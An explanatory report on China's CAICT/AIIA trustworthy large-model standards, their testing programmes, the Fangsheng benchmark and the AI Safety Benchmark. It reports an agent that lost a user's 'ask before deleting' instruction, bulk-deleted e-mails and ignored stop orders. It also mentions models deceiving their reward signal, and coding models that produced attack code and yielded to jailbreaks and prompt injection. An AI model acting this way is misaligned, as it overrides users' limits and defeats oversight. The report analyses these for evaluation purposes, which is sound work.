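# China's Trustworthy Large Model Standards from CAICT and AIIA

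## Who writes the standards and how the system began

The trustworthy AI large model standard system (可信AI大模型标准体系) is a family of voluntary Chinese standards that set requirements for developing, operating and applying large models. "Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for an AI model with very many parameters trained on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) write the standards. Companies submit models or products to CAICT, which tests them against the requirements, and can show the results to their customers.

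### One organisation under three names

CAICT is a think tank and testing body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, surveyed Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. They call CAICT influential: its experts often publish articles that set out the ministry's view of a current question, and they contribute to policy and legislation. CAICT is also one of the research institutions that make up the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*

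CAICT leads AIIA, an association of companies, universities and research bodies. Guest and colleagues cite a 2021 count of more than 500 members, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI.

The third name is the Key Laboratory for AI Critical Technology and Applications Evaluation, which belongs to MIIT and sits inside CAICT. Chinese ministries use "key laboratories" to direct research. An expert told Guest and colleagues that the laboratory does technical implementation and that CAICT manages it. Every description of the laboratory's work that they found prominently mentions CAICT, and they treat the two as one body. The laboratory's website is a subdomain of AIIA's, and until some time in 2024 its header named only CAICT. A company that applies for an evaluation may see CAICT, AIIA and the laboratory named on the same page, but it is dealing with CAICT in each case.

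CAICT also convenes the drafters. In July 2024 it called for organisations to help draft a guide to compliance management for general-purpose large models, led by its own intellectual property centre. CIB's *China's First Standard for Large Models in the Banking Industry Released* (2024) reports that CAICT released a standard for large models in banking the same month, with the bank as a core co-author. The standard covers uses such as customer service, fraud prevention and auditing. AIIA's work on AI that writes software ran from a proposed standard for code generation to evaluation datasets for code models and completed product assessments, according to SESEC's *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024), by a European standards expert posted to China.

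This is convenient because the people who know what a requirement was meant to catch are on hand when a product comes in for testing. But no separate body judges whether a product meets the requirement, and the companies that take the tests often have other dealings with the tester. For example, the Chinese AI company SenseTime and CAICT co-wrote *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), a research report on the trustworthiness of large models, to which Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu also contributed. CAICT later gave a SenseTime model the top rating in its first evaluation of multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text), which began in January 2025. SenseTime announced the rating in *A First in China*. A CAICT rating is therefore weaker evidence than a rating from a tester that had no hand in the standard and no joint work with the company, though none of this shows that SenseTime's rating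 was wrong.

### Kinds of standard, and what an AIIA/PG number denotes

Chinese standards differ in who approves them. The state standards authority approves national standards, which are labeled GB if mandatory and GB/T if voluntary. SAMR and SAC's *人工智能 大模型* (2025), on metrics and methods for evaluating large models, is a voluntary standard, numbered GB/T 45288.2-2025. Under China's Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, only national standards can be mandatory. Ministries approve industry standards for their own sectors. MIIT's plan for a committee on AI standards, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, puts the secretariat at CAICT.

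Industry bodies, not the state, issue alliance and association standards, but they must work within state rules. The Chongqing Association for Artificial Intelligence's *重庆市人工智能学会团体标准管理办法*, which covers that association's own standards, cites the Standardization Law and national provisions of 2019 and forbids any conflict with national or industry standards. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *上海市人工智能行业协会团体标准管理办法* defines association standards as standards for members or society at large to adopt, and encourages the association to seek their conversion into industry or national standards once conditions are ripe. These rules are not AIIA's, but they show how this type of standard works. Adoption is voluntary unless a contract, a customer or a regulator requires it.

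The standards in CAICT's system belong to this voluntary group and have numbers such as AIIA/PG 0074-2022, which give the alliance, a serial number and the year. PG is probably short for *pinggu* (评估), "evaluation". This is a guess, though the key laboratory's testing site uses the same two letters as its subdomain. Association standards usually carry the prefix T/, for *tuanti* (团体), "association". For example, the Internet Society of China's *人工智能 大规模预训练模型总体技术要求及评估方法* (2025), a standard on technical requirements and evaluation methods for large models that CAICT helped draft, is numbered T/ISC 0076-2025. The AIIA/PG numbers have no T/, so the number alone does not show that these standards belong to the formal series of association standards. However, the Internet Society's standard lists two AIIA/PG documents among its normative references, so a product must meet the AIIA clauses it refers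 to in order to comply fully.

### From AI testing in 2018 to the upgrade of March 2024

According to Guest and colleagues, CAICT has carried out third-party evaluations of AI systems since 2018, well before it had standards for large models. In 2019 AIIA drafted a "joint pledge" of self-discipline for the AI industry. The pledge listed high-level principles, and in it companies also agreed to help write standards to put those principles into practice.

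The evaluations carried the label "trustworthy AI" (可信AI) by 2021. That year the key laboratory tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies. CAICT has run the programme in rounds since then. The eighth round opened in February 2023, and the registration page for the ninth gives a running total of almost 300 products.

In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, AIIA announced an "industry-grade" evaluation system specifically for large models. In July 2023 CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institution, set up a joint centre for testing large models, whose five areas of work included a series of standards. A few days later, on 10 July, CAICT's evaluation team was circulating a guide titled 一文读懂可信AI大模型标准体系, roughly "Understand the trustworthy AI large model standard system in one article". The system is now known by the name used in that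 title. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, the internet regulator's binding rules, are also dated 10 July, but they do not include the standards.

Two more announcements followed within nine months. The table compares the four because the Chinese names differ in ways that English summaries tend to obscure.

| Date | What CAICT or AIIA announced | Chinese term | Version, as Guest and colleagues count |
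|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Industry-grade large model evaluation system | 评估体系 (evaluation system) | V1.0 |
| July 2023 | Trustworthy AI large model standard system | 标准体系 (standard system) | V2.0 |
| January 2024 | Fangsheng (方升) | 基准测试体系 (benchmark testing system) | V3.0 |
| March 2024 | A further upgrade of the trustworthy AI large model evaluation system | 评估体系 (evaluation system) | none |

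By the time of the March 2024 notice, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax. Several experts told Guest and colleagues that companies seek evaluation largely because a good score helps sell their products.

### A 2022 number on a series still in the works

The core of the system is a series whose title translates as "Evaluation methods for the technology and application of large-scale pre-trained models" (大规模预训练模型技术和应用评估方法). Part 4 covers trustworthiness, and the Internet Society cites it as AIIA/PG 0074-2022. But in a December 2023 report, SenseTime and CAICT wrote that CAICT "has started" (已经启动) work on the series. They also wrote that companies and universities were helping to speed up the release of trustworthiness standards, and complained that standards for evaluating large models were still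 scarce. This suggests that the series was not finished in 2022, despite the date in the Part 4 citation.

The number most likely dates from the start of the project. AIIA would have started the series and assigned its numbers in 2022, the year of the first evaluation system, and continued drafting through 2023. The Internet Society's standard has a similar small mismatch, with 2025 on its cover and 2024 in the headers of its inside pages. Alternatively, AIIA may have finished some parts in 2022 and left others open. SenseTime and CAICT describe Part 4 in the present tense as China's first trustworthiness standard for large models, which would fit a text that already existed.

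On either account, "2022" is poor evidence that companies were being held to a finished Part 4 that year. The text was certainly settled by March 2025, when the Internet Society published a standard that cites sections 6 to 9 of Part 4 by number.

### Whether Fangsheng is version 3

Guest and colleagues write that Fangsheng "appears to be V3.0" of the platform that CAICT launched in 2022. This is misleading as an account of the standards, though it has some basis. The same people run everything in the table, and Fangsheng covers many of the same topics, from capabilities to safety.

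The Internet Society's standard contains both requirements and benchmarks. One requirement is that a developer can record the version of a model during research and use. An evaluator answers yes or no, and can't find the answer by putting questions to the model. One benchmark is text classification, where the evaluator runs the model on a set of examples and reports the percentage it gets right. Conformity testing, the check of a product against a standard, can use both kinds of evidence. A benchmark produces only a score, so someone has to set the pass mark separately.

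The names and dates also suggest two lines of work. The version that Guest and colleagues count as V2.0 is titled a standard system, while Fangsheng is a benchmark testing system. In March 2024, about three months after Fangsheng appeared, CAICT announced that it had upgraded its trustworthy AI evaluation system "again" (再升级). If Fangsheng had been the new version of that system, CAICT would have been replacing it within months. A simpler explanation is that the evaluation system developed separately from 2022 to March 2024, with Fangsheng alongside it as a measuring tool. If so, CAICT can change Fangsheng's questions without changing a standard, and a Fangsheng score does not certify conformity to one.

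### What "trustworthy" and 安全 cover

"Trustworthy AI evaluation" ("Trusted AI" in SenseTime's English text) is mostly broader than the safety test an English reader will probably take it to mean. The 2021 evaluations had three categories. Guest and colleagues judge that two of them, product service testing and application maturity, dealt mainly with usefulness, such as the quality of machine translation. The third, trustworthiness risk, had many items on content governance, but the researchers could not find out what content it targeted. They conclude that the programme had limited relevance to safety.

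Later additions under the same label fit the pattern. In April 2024, CAICT opened "trustworthy AI agent" evaluations for systems that pursue goals rather than only produce text. The tests measured how well an agent used tools, how well it planned and how easy it was to use. A vendor can thus truthfully advertise a high "trustworthy AI" rating that has nothing to do with the product's safety, because what the rating measures depends on which standard the product was tested against.

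CAICT also uses "trustworthy" in a narrower sense, which applies to Part 4 of the core series. SenseTime and CAICT list the goals of trustworthiness for large models as reliability, robustness, security, fairness, accountability and explainability. This is close to what Western writers mean by trustworthy AI, and it leaves out commercial maturity.

"Security" in that list translates 安全性, whose root, 安全 (*anquan*), means both safety and security. Context sometimes shows which is meant. When SenseTime and CAICT describe tests of a model's 安全性, the testers try to hijack its output, extract its hidden instructions or get around its restrictions, so the word means security against attackers. When they discuss the 安全 of generated content, they are concerned with ethnic hatred, pornography, terrorism and politically or militarily sensitive material. "Safety" is the better translation there, though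 it stretches the English word. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) found a similar political element in a draft national standard on training data. According to CSET's introduction to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, the draft's concept of 安全 includes people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

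CAICT and AIIA have settled the translation themselves for one test by giving it the English name AI Safety Benchmark. Its questions range from physical health and gender bias to company secrets and politically sensitive content.

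## What the component standards require

The core series, AIIA/PG 0074, probably has five parts, on the development, capability, application, trustworthiness and operation of large models. The Internet Society's standard cites the full title of Part 4, "Trustworthiness requirements" (可信要求), but the titles of the other parts are uncertain. SenseTime and CAICT describe the series more loosely, as covering a model's development, deployment and application. CAICT was testing capability by June 2023, when a language model from the security company Qihoo 360 passed an evaluation of "basic capabilities", according to TechNode's *Qihoo 360's new AI product becomes first in China to pass industry appraisal* (2023).

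AIIA's own texts are hard to obtain, so the table illustrates such requirements with examples from the Internet Society's standard instead of AIIA's. The Internet Society's standard is publicly available and touches on all five topics.

| Topic | Who or what an evaluator examines | Example from the Internet Society's standard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The developer's training tools | Training can resume after an interruption | No test given |
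| Capability | The model | Text classification, translation, mathematical reasoning | Scores on sets of questions, or ratings by people |
| Application | A product for a particular sector | Support for customer service or network planning (recommended only) | Left to the evaluator, with a worked example for telecoms |
| Trustworthiness | Infrastructure, data, model and service | Compliance with sections 6 to 9 of AIIA/PG 0074 Part 4 | Whatever Part 4 requires |
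| Operation | The team that runs the service | Monitoring of computing resources and faults (recommended only) | No test given |

Many of the development requirements are easy to meet. A product must support "at least one" deep learning framework, at least one pre-training method and at least one model compression method. Anyone who has built a large model has already done most of this, so meeting the requirements shows that a platform is complete, but not whether its developer is good or mediocre. The standard also gives no method for checking these requirements, since its evaluation chapter applies only to the model itself.

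The capability tests are more demanding, but they leave the evaluator to choose the data sets, set the weight of each task and average the results. Two evaluators could follow the same procedure and give the same model quite different totals.

### Part 4 and the four layers of risk

Part 4 matters most for safety. According to the Internet Society's references, section 6 covers infrastructure, section 7 data, section 8 the model and section 9 the service. A 2023 report by SenseTime and CAICT divides the risks of large models in nearly the same way, into the framework, data, model and generated content. The report describes good industry practice and does not quote the clauses of Part 4, but CAICT was working on both at about the same time, so it is the best available guide to Part 4's purpose.

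The framework is the software developers use to build and train a model, such as Google's TensorFlow. Attackers who exploit a flaw in it can steal the training data or the model itself. SenseTime and CAICT cite the 24 vulnerabilities found in TensorFlow in September 2020, two of them critical. They recommend ordinary information security measures: regular scans and patches, access controls, encryption of the model's files, and a protected area of the processor where training can run without other programs reaching it.

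At the data layer, the concerns are where training material came from and what is in it. Developers may have collected personal information without consent, or someone may have planted harmful examples ("poisoning"). The report recommends that a company's legal and security staff review each source and keep a record of it. Engineers then filter the data with keyword rules or a language model and check whether, for instance, one sex or ethnic group dominates. Much of the evidence would be paperwork, which an evaluator can inspect without using the model.

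The model layer covers a broader range of risks, including attacks through prompts, weak performance on messy input, biased answers and abuse of the service by its users. In an indirect prompt attack, the harmful instruction sits in a web page or file that the model reads, so the user may never see it. SenseTime and CAICT want developers to list threats before they build the model, test it during training and use the failures in further training. They also want staff to handle complaints and suspend abusive accounts once the service is running.

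The last layer is generated content. SenseTime and CAICT distinguish three kinds of hallucination, in which an answer conflicts with the user's request, the model's earlier output or the facts. They recommend automatic filters followed by human review, with a record of the review's time, scope and outcome. They also recommend watermarks that carry the user's ID and a time stamp, but acknowledge that cropping or editing can make them unreadable.

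The Internet Society's standard differs from Part 4 in how it treats content. It names content as a fifth area of security and trustworthiness but lists requirements for only the other four. A product can therefore satisfy the standard's whole security clause without meeting any requirement that the clause labels as content safety. Part 4 may cover content in its section on services, or it may leave content to other documents, such as the internet regulator's rules.

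### The six aims as items to check

The Internet Society's standard also lists 13 "safety capability" items. They correspond fairly closely to the six aims that SenseTime and CAICT set for trustworthy models, although neither document includes this comparison.

| Aim | Practice in SenseTime and CAICT's report | Nearest items in the Internet Society's standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Recovery of interrupted training, checks that files are intact | Stable output, factual content | Yes or no for stability, a score for facts |
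| Robustness | Misspelled or reworded prompts | Coping with altered or unusual input | Yes or no |
| Security | Hostile prompts | Resistance to attack, attack success rate | Yes or no for resistance, a percentage for success rate |
| Fairness | Same question with a sensitive attribute changed | Safeguards against unfairness, consistent results | Yes or no |
| Accountability | Watermarks, records of uploads | Version records, logs | Yes or no |
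| Explainability | Training on step-by-step answers | Facts about the model, explanation of the algorithm, visible reasoning | Yes or no |

For 11 of the 13 items, the result is either "supported" or "not supported". That works for version records, which a developer either keeps or doesn't, but it works badly for explainability. A model that prints its reasoning passes the item on visible reasoning, even though the printed steps may not be what produced the answer.

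The score for factual content is more informative. The evaluator splits a long answer into individual facts and checks each one against a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of facts the source supports, so a model with 45 of 50 facts supported scores 90%.

### From requirement to evidence

The Internet Society's standard requires a model to be robust, meaning that it can cope with disturbed input such as wrong characters in a text, a partly hidden image or a noisy recording. Evaluators have to add a lot of detail to turn this requirement into a test. For text, SenseTime and CAICT say that testers introduce typing errors, swap words for synonyms, add irrelevant material or change the meaning, and then check whether the model's answers remain consistent and stable.

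Suppose a bank's chatbot correctly answers 90 of 100 questions such as "How do I cancel my card?" The evaluator then misspells a word in each question and asks again, and the chatbot gets 81 right. The standard requires a yes or a no based on this drop of nine, but it doesn't set a pass mark or say how many errors to put in each question. Five wrong characters make a harsher test than one, so a "yes" means little unless the evaluator publishes the pass mark and the number of errors used.

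Consistency is a good measure only when the altered question still means the same thing. If "cancel" becomes "activate", the right answer changes too, and a chatbot that gives the same answer as before has failed.

The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed, has a similar weakness even though it is a number. It depends on how good the attacks are, so an evaluator who uses an outdated list of well-known attacks will report a misleadingly low rate.

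To check fairness, the tester asks the same question twice and changes only a sensitive attribute. A lending model might be given two applicants with the same income and debts, one a man and one a woman. If it recommends the loan only for the man, the pair counts against it. SenseTime and CAICT mention age, country, sex and race, and the Internet Society adds ethnicity, belief and region. Sometimes the answers should differ. For example, a medical model should give different advice about a drug to a patient of eight and a patient of eighty. SenseTime and CAICT allow for this by having testers fit the comparison to the model's business, which again leaves the evaluator to decide when different treatment is justified.

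### How far the open standard can stand in for Part 4

The open text is good evidence of Part 4's structure but weaker evidence of its content, because it quotes none of Part 4's requirements. The 13 safety items are the open text's own, and Part 4 may be stricter, looser or different in other ways.

It also has a drafting error that should make readers cautious. Its definition of "fine-tuning", which normally means further training of a model on a smaller set of examples, repeats its definition of a "large model system" word for word, evidently because of a copy-and-paste mistake.

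Under the standard's rules for dated references, only the 2022 edition of Part 4 counts, even if AIIA later revises it. A company therefore needs to obtain that edition to comply, and a customer needs it to check the company's claim. The companies that help draft AIIA's standards presumably have the texts already, which gives them a head start.

CAICT's staff sometimes publish a text openly. Li, Su and colleagues (2024) posted a group standard in English as an Internet-Draft titled *A method for evaluating the capabilities of large language models deployed on hybrid cloud*. Internet-Drafts are working papers of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit one, so posting the text did not make it an IETF standard, and the draft expired in April 2025. But it shows that such documents don't have to be secret. If AIIA posted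 Part 4 in the same way, outsiders could check most of the guesses above.

### Platforms, data tools and sectors

Most of the newer standards cover what companies build around a model. Part 4 of AIIA/PG 0141-2024, "General capability requirements for AI development platforms", covers large models and is easy to confuse with Part 4 of the 0074 series. The Internet Society's standard relies on 0141 for bringing data into a platform, preparing the data, and building and managing data sets. The cited clauses cover engineering, while data security comes under the 0074 series, so a platform could satisfy those clauses and still have weak protection for personal information. CAICT has since led industry standards on similar platforms, which MIIT approved in 2026, according to *中国信通院牵头的大模型平台系列行业标准发布* (National Business Daily, 2026).

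Another group of standards covers tools that use large models to work with company data. DataFunSummit's *Progress and Standardization of Large Model + Data Intelligence Applications* summarises a CAICT presentation that listed standards for question-answering systems, knowledge graphs, data-analysis agents and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Each standard divides a product's abilities into domains, then into sub-domains and technical items. Judging by their titles, the standards mainly concern how well the tools work. Quality and safety overlap here because accurate retrieval can reduce false answers, but a company would want accurate retrieval even if safety were not a concern.

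The sector standards have a similar emphasis. For the banking standard, CIB focused on the range of uses a model can support and whether a bank can run it on its own systems. CTTL, a CAICT laboratory, has assessed a model for car-buying and car-service platforms, according to CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform*. CAICT also assesses AI platforms for marketing and customer service. It is unclear whether the car and marketing assessments use AIIA standards, so they may belong to the wider testing business rather than to this family of standards.

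### Agents and the Claw documents

Safety is more prominent in the recent work on agents. On 12 March 2026, National Business Daily reported that CAICT had started drafting a series of standards for "Claw" assistant agents and was looking for organisations to help write one on the agents' trustworthiness. The name evidently comes from OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their e-mail and other accounts so that it can act for them.

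One of the first documents, the "General framework for intelligent assistant benchmark testing" (智能助手基准测试通用框架), is still mostly about usefulness. It covers phone assistants and groups the tests into basic abilities, uses on the device and overall ability. The phone maker Xiaomi was among the first to take part. 环球网's report on its results, *Xiaomi miclaw 通过首批中国信通院可信AI手机端智能助手评测*, mentions memory across conversations, planning, phone calls and creative writing, as well as compliance and the protection of user data. But it reads like company publicity and doesn't explain how CAICT tested compliance or data protection. TechNode's *Xiaomi miclaw becomes one of the first to pass China's CAICT mobile intelligent assistant Claw evaluation* (2026) mistakenly calls the result a "regulatory approval". CAICT was testing the product against a technical specification, not licensing it.

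A separate assessment covers the security of Claw-type agents for businesses. The Chinese AI company Unisound was in the first batch to pass, in July 2026. *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布，云知声三项成果入选* (Qianlong, 2026) credits Unisound's product with a full audit trail and a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can affect. These features are sensible, but the account is promotional and gives no test results.

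The most detailed public description is of a guide to grading the security of assistant agents, which CAICT wrote with Xinhuanet (the state news agency's website) and others. Xinhuanet (2026), in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*, describes five levels, from basic protection at L1 to defence against advanced, persistent attackers at L5. The levels grade how well an agent's makers have protected it, not how independently it acts, although L3 is named "autonomous" and L5 "self-governing".

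The guide covers an agent's work from input to action. Developers must defend the agent against hostile instructions hidden in the input, keep the memories of separate sessions apart and grant only the permissions each task needs. A human must check risky actions. Where several agents work together, each must prove its identity, and the operator must monitor how they behave as a group. The guide adds rules for some sectors, such as human approval before financial agents move money and a review of government agents for "ideological security". Evaluators check compliance by reading documents, inspecting settings and trying to break in, which gives stronger evidence than a yes-or-no form filled in from the company's documents.

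The guide stresses that agents need an authoritative source of knowledge. Xinhuanet, which co-wrote the guide, points to Xinhua's own news archive as a suitable one, so it stands to gain from this recommendation. That is a reason to discount the guide's advice on content, though not its advice on permissions or sandboxes.

### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

Loss of control can occur in an ordinary product, as an incident in February 2026 showed. An executive connected OpenClaw to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During a long task, the agent compressed its record of the conversation, lost the instruction, and began deleting e-mails in bulk. Repeated orders to stop had no immediate effect, and the executive had to shut down the computer by hand.

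Fu Shan, a security specialist at CAICT, discusses the case in Cui Shuang's *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (2026). Fu thinks the underlying problem is that agents have no identity of their own that other systems can verify, so a mail server can't tell the user's actions from the agent's. This is plausible, because the server could have refused the agent's bulk deletion if the agent had a separate identity. But identity alone would not have made the stop command work. The guide's human check on risky actions would have helped more directly, provided that separate software enforced it rather than relying on the agent to retain an instruction.

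So the agent documents cover loss of control in this everyday sense, where a tool exceeds its instructions and is hard to stop. They seem to contain much less about a capable model that deliberately works against its overseers. The published descriptions don't mention tests of dangerous capabilities, such as how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it could copy itself to other computers, and none of the 13 items in the Internet Society's standard covers these. The closest item is resistance to attack, but it measures whether a model's restrictions hold, and a model with strong restrictions can still have very dangerous abilities. Part 4 could contain more, though nothing in the four areas that the Internet Society cites suggests that it does.

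In 2023, SenseTime and CAICT warned that a model may learn to deceive the system that rewards it during training, and so only appear to share human values. They called for automated oversight that can keep up with more capable models. However, they raised this in their outlook as a subject for research, not among the company practices they describe.

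## How models are tested and where Fangsheng fits

### From application to certificate

CAICT announces each round of tests, companies register, and the first products to pass get their certificates together as a "first batch". New rounds can follow government policy closely. When CAICT opened its first batch for AI marketing and customer service platforms, its notice cited the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 and a newer paper by three government bodies on AI agents.

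The standard used depends on the type of product. SenseTime's multimodal model was tested under "Technical Requirements and Evaluation Methods for Multimodal Foundation Models", which more than 60 organisations helped write. According to SenseTime, the test has four modules (core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised tests) and over 30 indicators.

There is little public information about what happens between registration and result. Many requirements concern records or tools, so CAICT presumably reads documents and watches demonstrations as well as running technical tests. It is unclear whether outside experts review the findings before CAICT decides the grade. The fee doesn't seem to be public either.

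The best clue to the timing is CAICT's dataset assessments, which carry the same "trustworthy AI" label. They take one to one and a half months on average, according to 澎湃新闻's *中国信通院人工智能研究所：个别机构假借名义开展AI数据质量评估技术服务* (2026), and CAICT also advises the client on how to improve the data. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI, gives a similar schedule for the 2026 safety tests, with testing in June and July followed by certificates and publicity.

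### Huawei Cloud's token service

The test Huawei Cloud passed in June 2026 is a good example of a conformity test because some of its pass marks are public. The product tested, MaaS ("model as a service"), lets customers use large models over the internet. Such services usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word.

CAICT tested the service against a standard on the quality of token services (人工智能词元（Token）服务质量能力要求). 证券时报's *华为云通过中国信通院“可信AI-Token服务质量评估”* (2026) lists its six dimensions, all of which Huawei Cloud satisfied:

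- model services
- performance
- trustworthiness
- operations and maintenance
- user experience
- metering and billing

These contain 24 core indicators, according to 中华网's *华为云MaaS获信通院高质量Token服务首批认证* (2026). Huawei Cloud met a performance baseline for general business use, which required the service to start answering within 0.9 seconds, produce at least 55 tokens a second and complete 99.9% of requests. At that speed, a 550-token answer takes about 11 seconds, and a customer who sends 100,000 requests a day could still see 100 fail.

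Most of this concerns service quality, not safety. Huawei Cloud also hosts other companies' models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, so the certificate covers the delivery of those models more than the models themselves. The trustworthiness dimension may go further, though neither account says what it contains. Both accounts also omit the speeds CAICT measured, so a customer can't tell whether Huawei Cloud passed easily or barely.

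Huawei Cloud received the certificate on 16 June at a CAICT seminar, where it also gave a talk. At the same event, CAICT, Huawei Cloud and other companies began preparing an AIIA working group on token services. Huawei Cloud, one of the first companies to pass, may therefore help shape later work on the same kind of service.

### Grades and named products

CAICT has no single grading scale. SenseTime's Level 4+ was the highest grade in the multimodal test, while other products receive only a pass. The table gives examples. The Baidu result comes from a news headline that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites. CAICT itself announced the certificate for Autohome, an online car-buying platform.

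| Product | Standard or subject of the test | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360's language model | Basic capabilities | June 2023 | Passed |
| Baidu AI Cloud's Zhenzhi (甄知) | Knowledge management with large models | March 2024 | "Highest level" |
| SenseTime's SenseNova | Technical requirements for multimodal models | 2025 | Level 4+ |
| Autohome's Cangjie | Multimodal capability for car services | Undated notice | Certificate, no grade given |
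| Xiaomi's miclaw | Phone assistants | 2026 | Passed |
| Huawei Cloud's MaaS | Token service quality | June 2026 | Passed |
| Unisound's agent product | Security of business agents | July 2026 | Passed |

Every result in the table is a success. CAICT doesn't appear to publish a list of products that failed, and a company that fails has no reason to announce it. CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations by March 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many passed. There seems to be no later total.

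### Fangsheng as a measuring tool

CAICT named Fangsheng after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. The name suits a benchmark, which measures performance but does not set a required level. In the token service test, for example, 80 tokens a second would be a benchmark result, while the rule that a service must reach 55 is part of a standard.

CAICT released Fangsheng in January 2024 with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the State Key Laboratory for Cognitive Intelligence and Tianjin University. Fangsheng covers general capabilities, the maturity of applications and services, and safety. CAICT described the design in a mid-2024 research report, 大模型基准测试体系研究报告. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the report gives the system four main purposes, including supporting regulation. In the report, CAICT calls the latent safety risks of AI a "sword of Damocles"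 and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concern that AI could take over from humanity.

CAICT has since updated parts of the system separately. ITBear科技资讯's *方升-Code2.0发布* (2026) reports a new September 2026 version of the coding test, built on real engineering tasks.

It is unclear whether Fangsheng scores count towards a certificate, though CAICT could use them as evidence for requirements about a model's capabilities.

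### The AI Safety Benchmark and its first round

Fangsheng's safety component began as a separate test, the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT built with AIIA's safety governance committee. Its bank holds 400,000 questions in Chinese, covering text, images and video. By August 2024 CAICT had sorted them into three groups:

- **Social ethics:** bias, mental and physical health, insults, public order and morality, and "AI consciousness".
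- **Data security:** personal privacy and company secrets.
- **"Bottom lines and red lines":** politically sensitive and illegal content.

The questions on "AI consciousness" cover "anti-human inclinations" and 权利诉求, "appeals for rights". The second phrase could be a misprint for 权力诉求, "power-seeking". The two sound identical, and the graphic that lists the phrase has two other obvious typos. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* considers "rights" more likely because Chinese legal scholars use the same phrase about AI. On either reading, the questions probably test what a model writes about itself and humans, which is weak evidence of how it would act with access to tools.

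CAICT published the first results in April 2024. It had tested eight models: Alibaba's Qwen1.5, Qihoo 360's 360gpt-pro, Zhipu's ChatGLM3, Baichuan, SenseTime's SenseChat, BAAI's AquilaChat2, the Shanghai AI Lab's InternLM and Meta's Llama 2. The models ranged from 6 billion to 72 billion parameters, so the test did not compare each developer's best model.

The round used 7,343 questions, less than 2% of the bank, in 12 categories:

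- personal information and company secrets
- psychological pressure and anti-human tendencies
- ethnic, religious and gender bias
- public order and morality
- dangerous chemicals
- pornographic and violent content
- intellectual property

Politically sensitive content is not among the 12, though it is in the bank. CAICT named the models it tested but did not say which model got which score.

### Two scores and the problem of refusals

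CAICT reported two scores for each model. The responsibility score (负责度评分) is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The safety score (安全评分) also counts questions that the model refuses to answer.

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and gives 700 good answers, 200 refusals and 100 bad answers. Its responsibility score is 700 ÷ 1,000, or 70%. Its safety score is (700 + 200) ÷ 1,000, or 90%.

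A model can earn a perfect safety score by refusing everything, though a chatbot that won't discuss stress or religion at all would be nearly useless. CAICT's second score, for responsibility, deals with this fairly well, since the same chatbot would get 0%. The gap between the two scores is exactly the share of refusals, which is 20 percentage points in the example. The safety score is misleading mainly when someone quotes it without the responsibility score.

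A harder problem is that a model should sometimes refuse, such as when a user asks how to make a nerve agent. It is unclear whether CAICT's graders count a polite refusal with an explanation as a good answer or as a refusal, which could greatly change the responsibility score. Both scores also seem to treat all bad answers alike. The example model would lose 10 points for a hundred mildly sexist remarks, and the same for a hundred working recipes for poison.

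### Later rounds and Ding's correction

In August 2024 CAICT added attack methods to the benchmark, such as prompt injection (hostile instructions slipped into the input) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). In the last quarter of 2024 it tested nine multimodal models and seven language models against such attacks, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding's 2025 review of three Chinese safety benchmarks. Ding found that CAICT's was clearly the most regularly updated of the three, with new results every quarter.

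Ding also argued that the updates had narrowed in scope. The first version covered topics such as anti-human tendencies, while the results for the first quarter of 2025 dealt only with hallucination. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, all fifteen models in CAICT's evaluation had hallucination rates above 10%.

In 2026 Ding withdrew the criticism because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models from July 2025. The correction seems only partly right. The tests show that CAICT had not narrowed its testing to hallucination, but they don't show that it still asks models the questions about anti-human tendencies.

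The coding tests are the most informative that CAICT has published. It examined 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. Testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. They looked for ordinary faults as well as help with cyberattacks. The newsletter AI Safety in China, by the consultancy Concordia AI, gives the main findings:

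| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-experts ask for attack code | Working code in 32.7% of attempts |
| Same task, harm possible without any changes to the code | 9.5% of outputs |
| Advanced prompt attacks | Models refused less than 40% of the time |
| Requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |

CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk. These tests come closer to measuring a dangerous capability than anything in the published standards, because they show whether a novice can get working attack code. But the models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

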